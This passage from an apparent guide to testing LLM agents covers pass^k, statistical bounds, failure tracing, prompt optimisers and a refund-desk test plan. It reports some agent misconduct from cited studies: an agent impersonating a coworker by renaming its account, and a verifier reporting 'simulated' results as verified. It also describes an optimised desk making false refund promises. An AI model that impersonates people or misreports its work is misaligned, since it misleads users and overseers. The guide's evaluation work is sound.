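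pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the s successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

With 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. It is very rough for a single letter, so the builder averages the estimates over many letters.

τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. Its agents serve simulated customers under a written policy, and a program checks the database at the end. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in one run but on only 25% in all eight runs (pass^8). Sierra reports that models now routinely exceed 80% in one run on the older τ-bench tasks. Sierra's newer banking tasks are harder because the agent first has to find the right rules among 698 documents.

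| Tasks | Model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% of tasks in 8 runs |
| Sierra's banking tasks | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% in 4 runs |
| Li and colleagues' business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% in 20 runs |
| Li and colleagues' business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% in 20 runs |
| Li and colleagues' business tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% in 20 runs |

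If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would solve only 0.03% of the tasks in all twenty runs. It solved 47.5% in all twenty, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as in version A. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to version B. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in twenty runs but only 10.9% every time.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 of the repeated tasks at least once in five runs but passed only 12 of those 24 in all five, so a single run can't show which passes are dependable.

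Success also depends on the kind of work. Claude Opus 5 averaged 80.7% on Li and colleagues' retail tasks but 50.0% on hotel and travel bookings. A shop therefore can't rely on a published average and has to test its own letters.

### What a clean record proves

For a rare violation, the builder may see no failures at all. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

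(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no violations appear in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. That is about 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. For 300 trials, a single violation raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation counts only trials in which the system could have broken the rule. If 2% of letters contain an ambiguous date, a random sample of 300 includes about six such letters. Even if the system obeys the rule in all six, its violation rate could still be as high as 39%.

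The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 letters ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the desk fails only on a kind of letter that isn't among the 30, repeating those letters won't reveal the failure. A check that detects only 80% of violations also raises the limit from 1% to 1.25%.

### Finding the component that failed

A failed test shows that the desk broke a requirement, but not which component was responsible. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team whose users complained that its system missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing, which records each step the system takes.

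With such a record, the builder can replay a failed letter with one component's output corrected. Suppose the desk fails on 60 old letters, and correcting the reader's facts fixes 14 of them. Correcting the checker's decision as well fixes another 39. The last 7 failures must come from the writer, the executor or the surrounding code. The builder starts with the reader because a corrected decision would hide any earlier mistake about the facts. The builder also runs each replay several times, because one success could be luck.

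In less orderly systems, an error can occur long before anyone notices it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues then studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. In the larger collection, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of two thirds of the run later. In 37 of that collection's 88 runs, the error entered before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Often the plan already contained a false assumption, and the marked step acted on it.

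In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. One verifier, for instance, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system changed its next action but still relied on the same false assumption.

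Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have failed again.

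These percentages are judgements about what might have helped, since nobody reran the systems with the controls in place. A Claude model read and labelled the runs, and the study did not measure how often people would agree with its labels. The study also covered only failed runs, so it does not show whether a judge that could have caught 74% of these errors would also have stopped many runs that were going well.

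A text search that didn't rely on the human labels showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the component that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labellers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. A builder who assumes that every failure comes from a model could spend weeks rewriting a prompt that didn't cause the problem.

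### How teams test agents in production

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 31 respondents who described their testing, 74% used human checking, 52% a model as a judge and 42% rule-based checks. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions in live use.

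The teams compensated by limiting what their agents could do. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some teams gave the agent read-only access or let it reach production systems only through a restricted interface. These figures date from 2025 and come largely from people in the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical.

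Model upgrades caused trouble because teams had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behaviour. Some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had little confidence about whether model updates improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging this, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task.

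*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners wanted automated tests but still relied heavily on human judgement. Human review is slow, but it can reveal violations that nobody has written a check for. It also gives a team material for new checks, and several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built their test sets this way.

*AURA* (2026) describes a more systematic practice, in which engineers keep every version of a prompt, can return to an earlier one, and compare results with past runs before they upgrade a model. They also found faults outside the prompts, including one that a test of the prompt alone would have missed. After someone wiped a database of categories, the system sorted every case into just two until the engineers restored the list.

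### Letting a program improve the prompts

Once the builder has test letters and checks, a program can use them to search for better prompts. DSPy, an open-source framework, treats the prompts in a pipeline as adjustable settings. The builder states what each component receives and returns, supplies example inputs, and writes a metric, which is a function that scores the pipeline's final output. An optimiser then repeats a simple loop:

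1. It runs the pipeline on the examples and records what each component received and produced.
2. A model proposes new instructions for a component, or the program adds successful cases from the record to its prompt.
3. The optimiser runs the changed pipeline, scores the results with the metric and keeps the better version.

The metric can score only the final result, so the builder doesn't need a correct answer for every handoff. The optimiser can then improve the reader's prompt by measuring how often the whole desk makes the right decision.

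GEPA, a newer optimiser that works with DSPy, also uses written feedback. A model reads records of a few runs, along with comments such as "the reply has 131 words", and rewrites one component's prompt to fix the problem. If the new version scores better on those few examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It keeps every version that does best on at least one example, and chooses among these for the next rewrite. GEPA can therefore keep a prompt that handles foreign currencies unusually well despite a mediocre average score, and later versions can build on it.

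Yang and colleagues' variants of COPRO, one of DSPy's prompt optimisers, raised compliance by only a few percentage points. Few teams use such tools. Pan and colleagues found prompt optimisers in 9% of the deployed systems whose developers answered the question, and only one of the 20 teams they interviewed had tried automated optimisation.

An optimiser improves only what its metric measures. Suppose the metric is the share of 1,000 letters that the desk handles correctly. With one set of prompts, the desk gets 940 right and never promises an unapproved refund. With another, it gets 950 right but promises an unapproved refund in 4 of the 50 letters it gets wrong. The optimiser selects the second set because a false promise lowers the score no more than any other mistake. If the metric scored only decisions, false promises wouldn't lower the score at all.

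The builder can change the metric so that any false promise disqualifies a prompt, but this only works if a false promise appears in the letters used to test that prompt. The optimiser may test each prompt on only 100 letters to save money. If a prompt produces a false promise in 4 of every 1,000 letters, there is a 67% chance that none of the 100 contains one. A metric based on a lenient model judge has a similar weakness, since the optimiser may select wording that breaks a rule but that the judge accepts.

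The winning score is also likely to be too high, because the optimiser chose the prompts that did best on those particular letters. The builder should test the final prompts on a separate set of letters kept out of the optimisation.

### A test plan for the refund desk

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. In a combined score, a gain in courtesy could hide a forbidden payment. The builder's plan below follows this advice, using illustrative figures.

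| Requirement | Letters it applies to | What the check examines | Letters | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the three payment rules | Refund forbidden by a rule | Payment records before and after | 3,000 | No violations |
| Do not promise a refund that awaits approval | Approval missing | The reply, read by staff | 600 | No violations |
| Pass on letters that mention an injury | Injury mentioned | Whether the letter reached the staff | 300 | No misses |
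| Make the right decision | Staff have agreed on a decision | The desk's decision | 1,000 | At most 6 wrong |
| Keep replies within 120 words | All | Word count of the reply as sent | The same 1,000 | No violations |
| Write courteously | All | A sample of replies, read by staff | 100 of the 1,000 | At least 98 courteous |

The number of test letters depends on how much harm a violation would do. If the test finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% for forbidden payments, 0.5% for promises and 1% for missed injuries. Only about 125 of the shop's 25,000 old letters mention an injury, so the staff write another 175 to reach 300, with varied wording such as "the kettle got my hand". If the desk misses one of the 300, the shop must fix the problem and test again with fresh letters.

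The builder also tests the payment function without a model, calling it with purchases 30 and 31 days old, refunds of 200 and 201 dollars, and the same request twice. During the main test, the builder counts the forbidden payments that the function blocks. If this number rises, no money is lost, but the checker or the executor has become less reliable, and more customers may receive a mistaken announcement.

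The desk handles 100 awkward letters from the set of 1,000 eight times each. If it fails on a letter every time, the builder looks for a missing rule or a lost fact. If it fails only sometimes, the builder considers adding a verifier and a retry, or sending such letters to staff.

A full round takes 5,600 runs of the desk and about six hours of staff reading. The builder repeats it whenever the shop changes the model or the provider. A change of provider matters because *Identical Runs, Different Results* warns that a model can behave differently on another service under the same name. The builder runs the automatic checks after every change to a prompt, schema or tool. The test still includes the letters for requirements left out of the prompts.

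When the model changes, the builder runs the old and new versions on the same letters and compares the results letter by letter. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests over repeated runs to find tasks on which an agent has become less reliable. Suppose the old model meets every requirement on 960 of 1,000 letters and the new one on 950. If each model had received a different sample of letters, a drop this small could easily be due to chance. But on the same letters, the new model fails on 12 that the old one handled and fixes only 2. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

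The builder reads those 12 letters, traces each failure to a component and adds similar letters to the test. The desk keeps using the old model until the new one meets every minimum or the provider stops offering the old one.
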